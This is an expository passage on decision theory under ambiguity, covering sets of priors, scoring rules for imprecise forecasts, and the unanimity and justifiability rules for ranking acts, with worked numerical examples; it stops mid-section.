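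This reply shows that a single prior can reflect the difference between good and bad evidence, but the difference appears only when more evidence arrives. If she has to make a single bet now, she treats the two coins alike. The evidential argument therefore works only if the quality of her evidence may affect a single choice, as it did for the people who preferred the known chances in Ellsberg's urn.

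Schoenfield finds sets of priors more tempting when the evidence is plentiful and messy, like the evidence about who will win the next presidential election. It seems absurd that such evidence should require a credence of exactly 0.63451. She points out that this doesn't establish that the right attitude is a set, because it might be indeterminate which attitude the person has or ought to have.

### Arbitrary priors and Savage's axioms

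Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that adopting an unsupported prior can be less rational than violating one of the axioms. They imagine a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". A listener who has never heard either word must give a probability that all cydophines are abordites. She could answer 72.3% without contradicting herself, but it would be odd to insist on that number.

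Savage's axioms require an agent's preferences to be consistent, but they put very few limits on what she believes. Someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all of them, and no amount of evidence will then change her mind. Gilboa and colleagues compare the axioms to the moral principle of treating equals equally, which a person can follow by treating everyone equally badly. Rational beliefs must also fit the evidence, and by a stricter standard, an agent should hold only beliefs that data and reasoning support. When they support no single prior, she can't both meet that standard and satisfy all the axioms.

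This matters most when a lot depends on the number. Suppose a government is considering war against a country that may be building nuclear weapons, and its experts disagree about how likely that is. If a probability of 90% would favour war and one of 20% would favour peace, the government can hardly defend a war by saying that it needed some prior and picked 90%. It could instead keep the peace unless it finds a good reason for war, which means accepting incomplete preferences and adding a default. Or it could plan for the worst case, as the maxmin rule does. Gilboa and colleagues admit that relying on a default looks like status quo bias, and that the maxmin rule violates the sure-thing principle, which they find very plausible. They claim only that an arbitrary prior isn't perfectly rational either, and that some situations may have no perfectly rational choice.

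They name two axioms that one might give up, completeness and the sure-thing principle. They would drop completeness for the cydophines. For a question that matters to economists, such as which party will hold the US presidency in six years, they would keep completeness "with a heavy sigh" and relax the sure-thing principle, because people will eventually make decisions and a model should cover those decisions. They don't list transitivity, so even if their argument succeeds, it supports the unanimity rule or the maxmin rule, and a defender of the justifiability rule needs a further argument.

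They also think we lose less by dropping completeness than economists usually assume, because Savage's theory requires an enormous number of comparisons. Suppose there are three actions, each of which might lead to any of three outcomes. A state specifies the outcome of every action, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. An act in Savage's sense is any assignment of outcomes to states, so there are 3²⁷ acts, or about 7.6 trillion. Completeness requires the agent to rank all of these acts, although she can perform only three of them.

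The argument is less convincing about what should replace the single prior. The case for a set of priors is strongest when the information sets the limits, as the numbers of winning and losing balls do for E, at 0.3 and 0.7. Nothing similar fixes a range for the weapons programme. An official who says "between 20% and 90%" has picked two numbers instead of the one the standard theory requires, and may have no better evidence for either than for a single probability.

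### The appeal to symmetry

The principle of indifference is a traditional way to find a prior without evidence. Under this principle, an agent who has no more reason to expect one possibility than another should give them equal probabilities. She has no more reason to expect a winning ball than a losing one among the 40 unknown balls, so she counts 20 of them as winners and gives E a probability of 0.5.

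But the answer depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose winning balls are green and losing balls are either blue or white. If she treats the three colours alike, a third of the unknown balls are green on average, and the probability of E is about 0.43. The bet is then worth 43 instead of 50, so whether she should prefer it to a sure 45 depends on whether she divided the balls by colour or into winning and losing. Gilboa and colleagues make the same point about the cydophines. "All cydophines are abordites" has a probability of one half if the only alternative is that not all of them are. It might have a probability of a quarter if she divides the possibilities into four: the cydophines are a subclass of the abordites, the abordites are a subclass of the cydophines, the two classes don't overlap, or they are logically independent.

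Two ways of dividing up the possibilities can agree about the next draw but disagree about what the urn contains. She could treat every number of winners among the 40 balls as equally likely, or suppose that a fair coin toss decided the colour of each one. Both methods give E a probability of 0.5. But the probability that the whole urn contains from 45 to 55 winning balls is about 27% by the first method and 92% by the second.

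Sometimes the symmetry is real, as in Ellsberg's urn, where everything the agent knows about black balls also holds for yellow ones. It would be strange for her to favour either colour, but she can treat them alike without giving each a probability of 1/3. She can instead hold a set of priors in which each colour's probability ranges from 0 to 2/3.

### White's coin puzzle

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White published a puzzle meant to show that such sets lead to inconsistent beliefs. Topey retells it with two characters, Jack and Mark, and it works just as well with the event E. Mark's priors for E run from 0.3 to 0.7, and Jack knows whether E has occurred. Jack takes a fair coin and paints over both sides so that Mark can't tell heads from tails. He writes "E" on one side and "not E" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "E" facing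 up.

Mark now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if E occurred, so he must have the same credence in both. But before the toss, his credence in heads was exactly 0.5 and his credence in E was a range. The standard method is to update each prior separately by the usual rules of probability, with these results:

| Prior for E | Heads, before the toss | Heads, if "E" lands up | Heads, if "not E" lands up |
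|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Whichever side lands up, Mark's credence in heads widens from 0.5 to the range from 0.3 to 0.7, which philosophers call dilation. White objects that Mark can foresee this change. According to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, someone who knows what his credence will be after he responds rationally to new evidence should already have that credence. By this principle, Mark should have the wider range before the toss, which is absurd because he knows the coin is fair.

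Joyce accepts the dilation but denies that Mark ends up with the same belief either way. The priors that make heads likely if the coin lands with "E" up make heads unlikely if it lands with "not E" up. The two final states therefore have the same range but are mirror images of each other, so Mark has no single future belief to adopt in advance.

Topey replies that differences of this kind don't normally matter. In his counterexample, Mark has precise credences about who came to a party: 0.3 for Amanda and 0.7 each for Becky and Carl. He knows that tomorrow a friend will tell him either that Amanda came if and only if Becky did, or that Amanda came if and only if Carl did. Either way, his credence that Amanda came will be 0.5. The two possible future states differ in whether they link Amanda's presence to Becky's or to Carl's, but he should obviously move to 0.5 today.

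The analogy is imperfect, though. At the party, Mark's only prior gives 0.3 today and will certainly give 0.5 tomorrow. In the coin puzzle, each prior gives each side of the coin a 0.5 chance of landing up, and the last two numbers in every row of the table average 0.5. Each prior therefore satisfies Reflection, and only the range as a whole seems to violate it. A range leaves out which prior gives which value, which is also why the bets on and against E can have the same range of values without being interchangeable.

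Topey also shows that Joyce's reply commits him to saying that Mark initially has different attitudes to a claim and its negation, even if Mark has no idea which is true. Joyce can accept this, though it sounds bad, because the prior that gives E 0.3 gives its negation 0.7.

So the puzzle reveals a drawback of sets of priors but doesn't prove that they are inconsistent. Before the toss, a bet that pays 100 on heads is worth 50 under every prior, and Mark prefers it to a sure 45. After he looks at the coin, the bet's value ranges from 30 to 70 across the priors, so under the unanimity rule he no longer has that preference. He knows in advance that he will lose it after a free look at the coin, whatever he sees.

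### Scoring a forecast

Another way to assess sets of priors is to ask whether they help a person to be accurate. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Someone whose credence is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she reports it honestly. If she reports 0.9 or 0.5 instead, she expects 0.25. In general, if her credence is p and she reports q, her expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², which is lowest when q = p. A score is strictly proper if, as here, an honest report always has a lower expected penalty than any other. Some reasonable-looking scores are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the distance from the truth rather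 than its square, she would expect 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.3 for reporting 1, so she would do better to exaggerate.

The Brier score is hard to extend to a range of probabilities. For the range from 0.3 to 0.7, three simple ways of assigning a single penalty each give a penalty that doesn't depend on whether E occurs, because the range is centred on 0.5.

| Part of the range that gets the score | Penalty | Problem |
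|---|---|---|
| Its midpoint | 0.25 | A plain forecast of 0.5 gets the same |
| Its least accurate member | 0.49 | A plain forecast of 0.5 always does better |
| Its most accurate member | 0.09 | The range from 0 to 1 always gets a perfect 0 |

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that the problem is general: there is no strictly proper scoring rule for imprecise probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler extend the result slightly and set out the assumptions behind it, which can't all be true:

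- The penalty depends only on the belief and on whether the event occurs.
- Similar beliefs get similar penalties.
- The penalty is a single number.
- If accuracy makes a belief rational from the agent's point of view, it does the same for any belief that is at least as accurate whatever happens.
- A rational agent regards only her own belief as rational on grounds of accuracy (strict immodesty).
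- Some rational beliefs are sets of probabilities.

Schoenfield has a related proof. When E occurs, the range gets some penalty between the best and the worst possible. The penalties for precise forecasts vary continuously between the same two limits, so some precise forecast q gets the same penalty as the range. If either q or the range did better than the other when E doesn't occur, it would never be worse and would sometimes be better. Schoenfield assumes that this can't happen, because her opponents think that for each of these beliefs, some body of evidence requires it, and evidence could hardly require a belief when another is never worse and sometimes better. The range and q must therefore get the same penalty whether or not E occurs.

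An interest in accuracy can therefore never give anyone a reason to prefer the range to q. This is especially awkward for Joyce, because he thinks rules of evidence matter only as a means to accuracy.

Joyce responds by giving up the assumption that accuracy is a single number. Schoenfield has a second result for this case. She assumes that the accuracy of a belief about one coin toss depends only on the credences in heads and tails and on which of them is true. A range centred on 0.5 is then as accurate if the coin lands heads as it is if the coin lands tails, and the same holds for a precise credence of 0.5. If either belief were more accurate than the other in one case, it would be more accurate in both, which her earlier assumption rules out. So neither is ever more accurate than the other, and accuracy can't explain why someone who knows that a coin is fair must have a precise credence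 of 0.5. Schoenfield concludes that those who want accuracy to explain this should deny that ranges are even permissible.

Without numerical scores, however, some beliefs may not be comparable in accuracy, in which case the ranking of beliefs by accuracy is itself incomplete. One belief can then be never less accurate than another without always being at least as accurate. Schoenfield's argument assumes that a belief can't be rationally required if some alternative is never less accurate. That is plausible when the two beliefs are equally accurate, but less so when they can't be compared, because other considerations, such as fit with the evidence, might then decide between them.

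Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would give up strict immodesty instead. They ask why someone who gives rain a probability of 0.9 should have to regard 0.901 as irrational. Their milder condition requires a rational agent to regard her own belief as rational but allows her to regard other beliefs as rational too. They describe the scores that satisfy this condition. They also report that Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb, who put accuracy first, draw the opposite conclusion and reject sets of priors.

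Together, these results show that a defender of sets of probabilities can't copy the standard accuracy argument for precise probabilities. Sets would be irrational on these grounds only if all rules for belief came from accuracy, which conflicts with the most natural reading of the evidential argument.

### Asking forecasters for a range

Because of the impossibility result, a client can't get an honest range just by paying a forecaster according to a strictly proper score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proposes a way round this that requires the decision-maker who will use the forecast to share her aggregation rule, which is her method for combining the probabilities in the set when she decides.

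The example of a forecaster whose priors for E range from 0.3 to 0.7 shows why this helps. Which single forecast is best depends on the prior she uses. Under the prior of 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21 and a forecast of 0.7 has one of 0.37. Under the prior of 0.7, these penalties are reversed. Suppose the decision-maker announces a plan to toss a coin after receiving the report, use either the lowest or the highest probability in it, and apply the Brier score to that number. If the forecaster evaluates her lowest probability using the prior of 0.3 and her highest using the prior of 0.7, her best report is the honest one, 0.3 to 0.7.

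This makes ranges more useful in practice, but it doesn't answer Schoenfield. The forecaster's reward now depends on how someone else plans to use the forecast, so it no longer measures only how close her beliefs are to the truth.

A forecaster may have a reason, unrelated to his own accuracy, to report a range of probabilities. A cautious client who follows the maxmin rule needs the figure 0.3 to value a bet on E and 0.7 to value a bet against it. A forecaster who doesn't know which bet the client will face has to give him both.

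## Two ways of ranking acts with several probabilities

When an agent has several priors, each one gives a complete ranking of all acts, and the rankings conflict. She could base her preferences only on the comparisons that all her priors support, or on every comparison that at least one of them supports. Economists have found axioms equivalent to each rule, so one can see exactly what an agent keeps when she gives up completeness or transitivity.

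### The unanimity rule

*Knightian Decision Theory* (Bewley 1986, published in a journal in 2002) drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for subjective expected utility. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people know the chances, from uncertainty, where they don't. Bewley also assumed that an agent keeps the status quo unless she prefers the alternative, but one can study the preferences without this assumption.

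Write P for the agent's set of priors and E_p(f) for the expected utility of f under the prior p. The unanimity rule is then:

f ≽ g if and only if E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for every p in P.

The agent strictly prefers f to g if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every prior and higher under at least one. She is indifferent if the two acts have the same expected utility under every prior. She has a preferential gap if f has higher expected utility under one prior and g has higher expected utility under another.

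In their paper on objective and subjective rationality, Gilboa and colleagues show that the rule is equivalent to these axioms:

- Transitivity and independence, as in the standard theory.
- Reflexivity: every act is at least as good as itself.
- Monotonicity: if the outcome of f is at least as good as that of g in every state, then f ≽ g.
- Continuity: if mixtures of f and g are at least as good as h for mixing weights that approach a limit, the mixture at the limit is too. The same holds for "at most as good".
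- Non-triviality: she strictly prefers some act to another.
- Completeness for constant acts only.

An agent's preferences satisfy all of these axioms exactly when some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors represent the preferences by the unanimity rule. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. The set of priors is unique, though without the convexity condition many sets would represent the same preferences. The utility function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit. The axioms are those of subjective expected utility, except that completeness is required only for constant acts.

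Because the set is unique, an observer can work out an agent's priors from her preferences. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) defines "the probability of E is at least 0.3" as a preference for a bet on E over a lottery with a known 30% chance of the same prize. The agent from the running example prefers the bet on E to this lottery, but not to one with a 31% chance. She prefers a lottery with a 70% chance to the bet, but not one with a 69% chance. So her priors for E must run from 0.3 to 0.7.

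Gilboa and colleagues defend transitivity and independence as rules of inference for preferences that an agent could prove to others from accepted facts. If she can prove that f is at least as good as g, and g at least as good as h, she can combine the two proofs to rank f and h. She can also add the usual argument for independence to her proof about f and g, and so prove the same for mixtures. But for some pairs of acts, she may have no proof in either direction. This is a good case for giving up completeness but keeping transitivity, provided that a preference is a judgement one could defend to others.

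### From the axioms to a set of priors

The axioms imply a set of probabilities even though they don't mention probabilities. The proof starts with the constant acts. The agent's preferences among these are complete and transitive and satisfy continuity and independence, so she has a utility function of the usual kind. She can then write any act as a list of utilities, one for each state. If the first number is the utility when E occurs, the bet on E is (100, 0) and a sure 40 is (40, 40).

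Independence implies that only the difference between two such lists matters. If f ≽ g, and f′ exceeds g′ in each state by the same amount as f exceeds g, then f′ ≽ g′.

1. Mixing f and g half and half with g′ preserves their ranking, so ½f + ½g′ ≽ ½g + ½g′.
2. Since the differences are equal, ½f + ½g′ has the same utility in every state as ½f′ + ½g. She can swap one for the other, which gives ½f′ + ½g ≽ ½g′ + ½g.
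3. Independence also works in reverse, so she can remove g from both sides. This leaves f′ ≽ g′.

For example, the bet on E minus a sure 40 is (60, −40). An act that pays 80 on E and nothing otherwise, minus an act that pays 20 on E and 40 otherwise, is also (60, −40). She must therefore treat the two comparisons alike.

Her preferences are now determined by a set of acceptable differences, where a difference is acceptable if she weakly prefers the first act to the second. Multiplying an acceptable difference by a positive number gives another one, because mixing both acts with the same third act shrinks their difference without changing her preference. Adding two acceptable differences also gives an acceptable one by transitivity, since f ≽ g and g ≽ h imply f ≽ h, and f − h is the sum of f − g and g − h. A set with these two properties is called a convex cone. Monotonicity puts every difference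 without negative entries in the cone, and continuity makes the cone contain its boundary.

A closed convex cone is the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it. Each half-space consists of the differences d for which some weighted sum Σ w(s)·d(s) is at least 0. None of the weights can be negative, because the cone contains differences that are positive in one state and zero in all the others. If we rescale the weights to add up to 1, they form a probability distribution. A difference is therefore acceptable exactly when its expected value is at least 0 under all of these distributions, which is the unanimity rule.

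For the priors from 0.3 to 0.7, a difference (a, b) is acceptable if 0.3a + 0.7b and 0.7a + 0.3b are both at least 0. So she will risk 3 in either state only if she could gain at least 7 in the other. If she takes the bet instead of a sure 40, she risks 40 to gain 60, but she would need at least 93⅓. If she takes the sure 40 instead, she risks 60 to gain 40, which is even worse. Neither difference is acceptable, so she has a gap.

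Full completeness would require an agent to accept every difference or its opposite. Nau points out that the cone would then expand to a half-space and the representing set would shrink to a single member. For example, an agent whose only prior for E was 0.5 would risk 1 to gain 1 by betting either on E or against it.

### Gaps from beliefs and gaps from tastes

Since these axioms let an agent rank all constant acts, including lotteries with known chances, the gaps in her ranking come from her beliefs. If someone told her how many of the 40 unknown balls win, she would have a single prior for E and could rank the bet against any sum.

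More information about the states would not help the person who has to choose between law and philosophy. Her two careers are constant acts, and she can't rank even those. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call this indecisiveness in tastes, as opposed to indecisiveness in beliefs. They find axioms for a model in which the agent has one prior p but a set U of utility functions:

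f ≽ g if and only if Σ p(s)·u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)·u(g(s)) for every u in U.

Suppose one of her utility functions assigns 10 to law and 6 to philosophy, and another assigns 6 to law and 10 to philosophy. If a fair coin decides her career, her expected utility is 8 under both functions. She knows all the chances, which rules out any incompleteness due to beliefs, but she still can't rank the coin toss against either career.

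The two models are more similar than they look, because in both the agent accepts a comparison only if it holds for every member of a set. Ok and colleagues show that, given independence and continuity, a partial form of completeness characterises the two models jointly.

Many people are probably indecisive in both ways. Riella (2015) gives axioms for such agents in *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty*. The mathematics is harder because each member of the representing set may be a pair of a probability distribution and a utility function. Nau notes that such a set is usually not convex and may even fall into separate pieces, so the half-space argument is hard to apply directly.

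Someone who can't rank the bet on E against a sure 40 may have trouble for reasons other than ambiguity. If she also can't rank the 40 against a lottery that pays 100 with a known chance of one half, her difficulty lies at least partly in her tastes. Completeness for constant acts rules out this case by assumption. The assumption is useful for studying ambiguity by itself, but how many real gaps in people's rankings come partly from tastes is an empirical question.

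### The justifiability rule

Lehrer and Teper (2011), in *Justifiable preferences*, study agents who need the support of only one prior:

f ≽ g if and only if E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for some p in P.

This rule satisfies completeness because under any prior, one of the two acts has an expected utility at least as high as the other's, and the rule needs only one such prior to rank that act at least as high. When the priors disagree, the rule ranks the acts as tied, whereas the unanimity rule would leave them unranked.

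Nakamura and Yanagita restate the axioms that lead to the rule. The agent ranks all constant acts, as before, and satisfies reflexivity, non-triviality, continuity and independence. But she satisfies only a weaker form of transitivity, called unambiguous transitivity. It allows her to infer f ≽ h from f ≽ g and g ≽ h only if, in one of those two comparisons, the first act's outcome is at least as good as the second's in every state. For example, she regards the bet on E as at least as good as a sure 60, and a sure 60 is better than a sure 50 in every state, so she must regard the bet as at least as good as 50. The axiom doesn't apply to the chain from 40 to the bet to 60, because each comparison depends on whether E occurs.

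The remaining axioms are completeness and one called favourable mixing. It covers cases where f is worse than g, but mixing f with a third act h produces something at least as good as g:

if g ≻ f and αf + (1−α)h ≽ g, then λf + (1−λ)h ≽ g for every λ between 0 and α.

Since f is worse than g, a mixture of f and h can be at least as good as g only because of h, so increasing the share of h should not make the mixture worse than g. For example, let f be a sure 10, g a sure 40 and h the bet on E. Under the prior of 0.7, a half-and-half mixture of f and h is worth 40, so it is at least as good as g. If the share of h rises to three quarters, the mixture is worth 55 under the same prior.

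Lehrer and Teper prove that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function and some set of priors represent them by the justifiability rule. The proof again uses a cone of acceptable differences, but this cone isn't convex. Choosing a sure 40 over the bet gives the difference (−60, 40), which has an expected value of 10 under the prior of 0.3. Choosing the bet over a sure 60 gives (40, −60), which has an expected value of 10 under the prior of 0.7. Both differences are acceptable, but their sum isn't. It is (−20, −20), the difference between a sure 40 and a sure 60, and its expected value is −20 under every prior.

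Favourable mixing makes the set of unacceptable differences convex, meaning that any mixture of two unacceptable differences is also unacceptable. Suppose that f and h are both worse than a sure 0, but some mixture of them is at least as good as 0. By favourable mixing, any mixture with a larger share of h would also be at least as good as 0. By continuity, so would h itself, which contradicts the assumption. This convex set is also an overlap of half-spaces, each corresponding to a prior. A difference is unacceptable when its expected value is negative under every prior, so it is acceptable when its expected value is at least 0 under some prior.

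If an agent has only one prior, both rules reduce to subjective expected utility. Nakamura and Yanagita show that this is the only case in which either rule satisfies both completeness and transitivity. In every other case, preferences that follow the unanimity rule are incomplete, and preferences that follow the justifiability rule are intransitive.

### The bet on E under the two rules

The second column of the table gives the advantage of the first act over the second as the prior for E rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The opposite bet pays 100 if E does not occur.

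| Comparison | Advantage of the first act | Unanimity rule | Justifiability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bet and a sure 20 | 10 to 50 | Prefers the bet | Prefers the bet |
| The bet and a sure 30 | 0 to 40 | Prefers the bet | Indifferent |
| The bet and a sure 40 | −10 to 30 | Gap | Indifferent |
| The bet and a sure 60 | −30 to 10 | Gap | Indifferent |
| The bet and a sure 80 | −50 to −10 | Prefers 80 | Prefers 80 |
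| The bet and the opposite bet | −40 to 40 | Gap | Indifferent |
| A sure 60 and a sure 40 | 20 | Prefers 60 | Prefers 60 |

Under the unanimity rule, her preference for 60 over 40 does not violate transitivity, because transitivity applies only to chains of weak preferences and she has no weak preference between the bet and either sum. Under the justifiability rule, her indifference is intransitive, because she is indifferent between the bet and each sum but prefers 60 to 40.

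A wider range of priors leaves more pairs of acts unranked under the unanimity rule and creates more ties under the justifiability rule. If her priors for E ran from 0 to 1, the unanimity rule would leave the bet unranked against every sure sum between 0 and 100, and the justifiability rule would make it tie with all of them.

Neither rule produces the usual preferences in Ellsberg's urn, because both rules satisfy independence and those preferences violate it. A bet on red is better than a bet on black under some priors and worse under others, and the same is true of the other pair of bets. Both pairs are therefore unranked under the unanimity rule and tied under the justifiability rule. An agent who follows either rule may still choose the bets with known chances, but she doesn't prefer them.

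### Why justifiable preferences have no strict cycles

The justifiability rule produces no strict cycles, because a strict preference needs the support of every prior:

f ≻ g if and only if E_p(f) > E_p(g) for every p in P.

Strict preference is therefore transitive, so weak preference can violate transitivity among three acts only when there are two ties and one strict preference, as in the example with 40, the bet and 60. Suppose that f ≽ g and g ≽ h, but h ≻ f. If she strictly preferred f to g, she would also strictly prefer h to g, which contradicts g ≽ h. If she strictly preferred g to h, she would also strictly prefer g to f, which contradicts f ≽ g. Both weak preferences must therefore be ties.

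As a result, any finite menu contains at least one option to which she strictly prefers no other. Otherwise, she could keep moving to something better until she returned to an option she had already left, which would be a strict cycle. From a menu of 40, 60 and the bet, for example, she can reject the 40 and keep the other two. An agent with cyclic preferences may have a reason to reject every option on a menu.

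### Preferring the act that is more likely to do better

Bouyssou and Pirlot (2008), in *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty*, analyse a less well-behaved intransitive rule, which researchers in artificial intelligence proposed because it needs so little information. An agent who follows it prefers one act to another if she thinks the first is more likely to have the better outcome. She must be able to rank outcomes and compare the likelihood of events, but she doesn't need numerical utilities.

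Consider three bets on one roll of a fair die.

| Bet | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Y | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Z | 10 | 20 | 30 |

X pays more than Y unless the die shows 3 or 4, so it has a two-thirds chance of doing better. Y has the same chance of beating Z, and Z of beating X. Her preferences therefore form a strict cycle, X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X. Condorcet's paradox has the same structure, with majorities of voters preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The cycle does not come from ambiguity, because the die is fair. With a single prior, each bet has an expected value of 20, so the unanimity and justifiability rules both rank all three equally.

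The cycle also remains after a small payment, since X with 1 less in every case still has a two-thirds chance of doing better than Y. The Upfront Money Pump therefore works on this agent. If she holds X, she will pay 1 to keep it because she foresees that refusing would leave her with Y.

The cycle arises because the rule does not account for the size of gains and losses. X pays 10 more than Y on four faces of the die and 20 less on the other two, but an agent who follows the rule counts only the number of faces on which each act pays more. An agent who follows the justifiability rule may use different priors for different comparisons, but within each comparison she weighs how much she could gain or lose.

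Independence doesn't prevent such cycles, since Bouyssou and Pirlot prove that all preferences of this kind satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle. But they can violate favourable mixing. Suppose that f pays 10, 40 and 10 in the three columns of the table, and h pays 10, 10 and 40. A sure 20 beats f on four of the six faces. If the agent values a mixture in each state by its expected payoff, a half-and-half mixture of f and h is worth 10, 25 and 25, which beats the sure 20. If the share of h rises to 90%, the mixture is worth 10, 13 and 37, and the sure 20 is preferred again. Given the other axioms for the justifiability rule, favourable mixing excludes strict cycles because it ensures that two unacceptable differences never add up to an acceptable one.

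Under ambiguity, the more-likely-to-do-better rule can also leave some acts unranked. The bet on E does better than a sure 40 exactly when E occurs, and E is more likely than not under some of the agent's priors but not under others. If she judges one event more likely than another only when it is more likely under every prior, she can't rank the bet against the sure 40. The rule can thus violate both completeness and transitivity, whereas the unanimity and justifiability rules each violate only one.

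### Judging by one rule and choosing by the other

*Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues, 2016) combines the two rules in a single agent. Her mental preferences, which are her judgements about her own well-being, follow the unanimity rule. Her behavioural preferences, which describe what she chooses, follow the justifiability rule. When she has to take either f or g, a weak behavioural preference for f means that she may choose f, and a strict one means that she always does. A 2018 revision by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues expresses this in frequencies. She chooses f every time if her preference is strict, and at least some of the time if it is weak.

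On this reading, the failure of transitivity is much less strange. In an example adapted from the economist David Kreps, a consumer prefers 4 cans of beer and 11 bottles of wine to 3 cans and 10 bottles, but can't compare either bundle with 20 cans and 6 bottles. She may sometimes take the 3 cans and 10 bottles over the 20 and 6, and sometimes the 20 and 6 over the 4 and 11. She will never take the 3 and 10 over the 4 and 11, because she would get less of both. None of these choices conflicts with her judgements. In the running example, 40 corresponds to the 3 cans and 10 bottles, the bet to the 20 and 6, and 60 to the 4 and 11.

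Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the model from the axioms for the unanimity rule, a continuity axiom for behaviour, and two conditions that connect judgement and choice:

- Possibility: if she doesn't judge f to be at least as good as g, she may choose g over f.
- Strong consistency: if she judges f to be better than g, and would still do so after any sufficiently small change to the two acts, she always chooses f over g.

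These assumptions hold exactly when the same utility function and the same set of priors represent both relations, with the unanimity rule applied to judgements and the justifiability rule to choices. The decision maker's judgements then completely determine which choices she may make.

She judges the bet to be better than a sure 30 because it is worth at least 30 under every prior and more under all but one. If the sum rises to 30.01, the money is worth more under her lowest prior, and she no longer prefers the bet. Requiring her always to choose f whenever she judges it to be better might seem simpler, but she would then choose the bet every time against 30 and might turn it down for a cent more, which would be odd. Under strong consistency, she always chooses f only if it has a higher expected utility under every prior, which is exactly strict preference under the justifiability rule.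 That is why the two rules disagree in the second row of the table for the bet on E.

An observer can also work back from her choices to her judgements. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, provided there aren't both a best and a worst outcome, she judges f to be at least as good as g exactly when two things are true:

- If she may choose some act over f, she may also choose it over g.
- If she may choose g over some act, she may also choose f over it.

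The test reveals a gap in how she ranks the bet on E and a sure 40, even though she sometimes takes the bet and sometimes the money. She may choose a sure 35 over the bet but never over 40, so she doesn't judge the bet to be at least as good as 40. She may also choose the bet over a sure 60, but she never chooses 40 over 60, so she doesn't judge 40 to be at least as good as the bet either. Two identical banknotes would pass the test in both directions, because any act she may choose over one she may also choose over the other.

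In this model, the agent's judgements in small-improvement cases are incomplete and her choices show intransitive indifference, so we no longer have to choose between the two descriptions. But the model doesn't support the view that considered judgements may be intransitive, because it makes the agent's judgements transitive. The intransitivity appears only in her choices, where weakly preferring an option means only that she may choose it.

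The agent could instead turn her judgements into choices with the maxmin rule, which preserves transitivity. Gilboa and colleagues combine it with the same unanimity rule. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe the difference between the justifiability and maxmin rules as the "cost of completeness": their agent's choices violate transitivity, while the maxmin agent's violate independence.

They also consider an agent who finds some of her priors less plausible than others. Each prior p carries a penalty c(p), and she may choose f over g only if some prior gives f an advantage at least as large as its penalty:

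E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) + c(p) for some p in P.

Suppose the penalty is 0 for a prior of 0.5 and grows with the square of the distance from it, reaching 10 at 0.3 and 0.7. The bet on E then ties with sure sums from 40 to 60, rather than from 30 to 70 as before. She now always chooses the bet over a sure 35, although she doesn't judge it to be better. Two people with the same priors and utilities can therefore behave differently if they assign different penalties. Strict cycles are still impossible, because at least one prior carries no penalty, and she always chooses f over g only if f has the higher expected utility under that prior.

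## Relaxing each axiom only in part

Preferences under the unanimity rule can be incomplete, and those under the justifiability rule can be intransitive. In *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, Nakamura and Yanagita study intermediate cases. They start from a model in which both axioms can fail, then restore completeness, a weak form of transitivity, or both.

### A committee divided into panels

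If each prior is the opinion of one committee member, we can also suppose that the members sit on several panels, each with its own set of priors. The agent weakly prefers f to g if at least one panel unanimously supports f:

f ≽ g if and only if there is a panel P such that E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for every p in P.

Nakamura and Yanagita call these generalized Bewley preferences. They interpret the panels as several selves in one person's mind, or as experts whose opinions a group has to combine. The model reduces to the unanimity rule when there is only one panel, and to the justifiability rule when every panel has only one member. Lehrer and Teper had already derived it by dropping completeness and favourable mixing from their axioms for the justifiability rule.

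Suppose the agent with the bet on E has two panels instead of a single range of priors. One panel's priors for E run from 0.3 to 0.5, so its members value the bet at 30 to 50 and agree that a sure 50 is at least as good. The other panel's priors run from 0.6 to 0.8, so its members agree that the bet is at least as good as a sure 60. The agent accepts both verdicts. She can rank the bet against any sure sum, but she is indifferent between the bet and every sum from 50 to 60.

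If the ranges are instead 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.8, both panels split between the bet and a sure 55, so she has a preferential gap.

| The panels' ranges for E | The bet is at least as good as | At least as good as the bet | Sums strictly between 50 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 and 0.6–0.8 | 60 or less | 50 or more | Tied with the bet |
| 0.3–0.6 and 0.5–0.8 | 50 or less | 60 or more | Unranked against the bet |
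| 0.3–0.55 and 0.55–0.8 | 55 or less | 55 or more | Worse than the bet below 55, better above |

The same agent can have both ties, which come from disagreement between panels, and gaps, which come from disagreement within them. Suppose events E and F can't both occur. One panel assigns E a probability of 0.3, the other assigns it 0.6, and both allow F any probability from 0.2 to 0.4. A bet that pays 100 on E then ties with every sum from 30 to 60, while a bet that pays 100 on F is unranked against every sum strictly between 20 and 40. Her preferences therefore violate transitivity for bets on E and completeness for bets on F.

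### Constant-bound transitivity

If we add full transitivity to this model, only the unanimity rule is left. Nakamura and Yanagita therefore propose a weaker condition, constant-bound transitivity, which applies only to chains that begin and end with a constant act:

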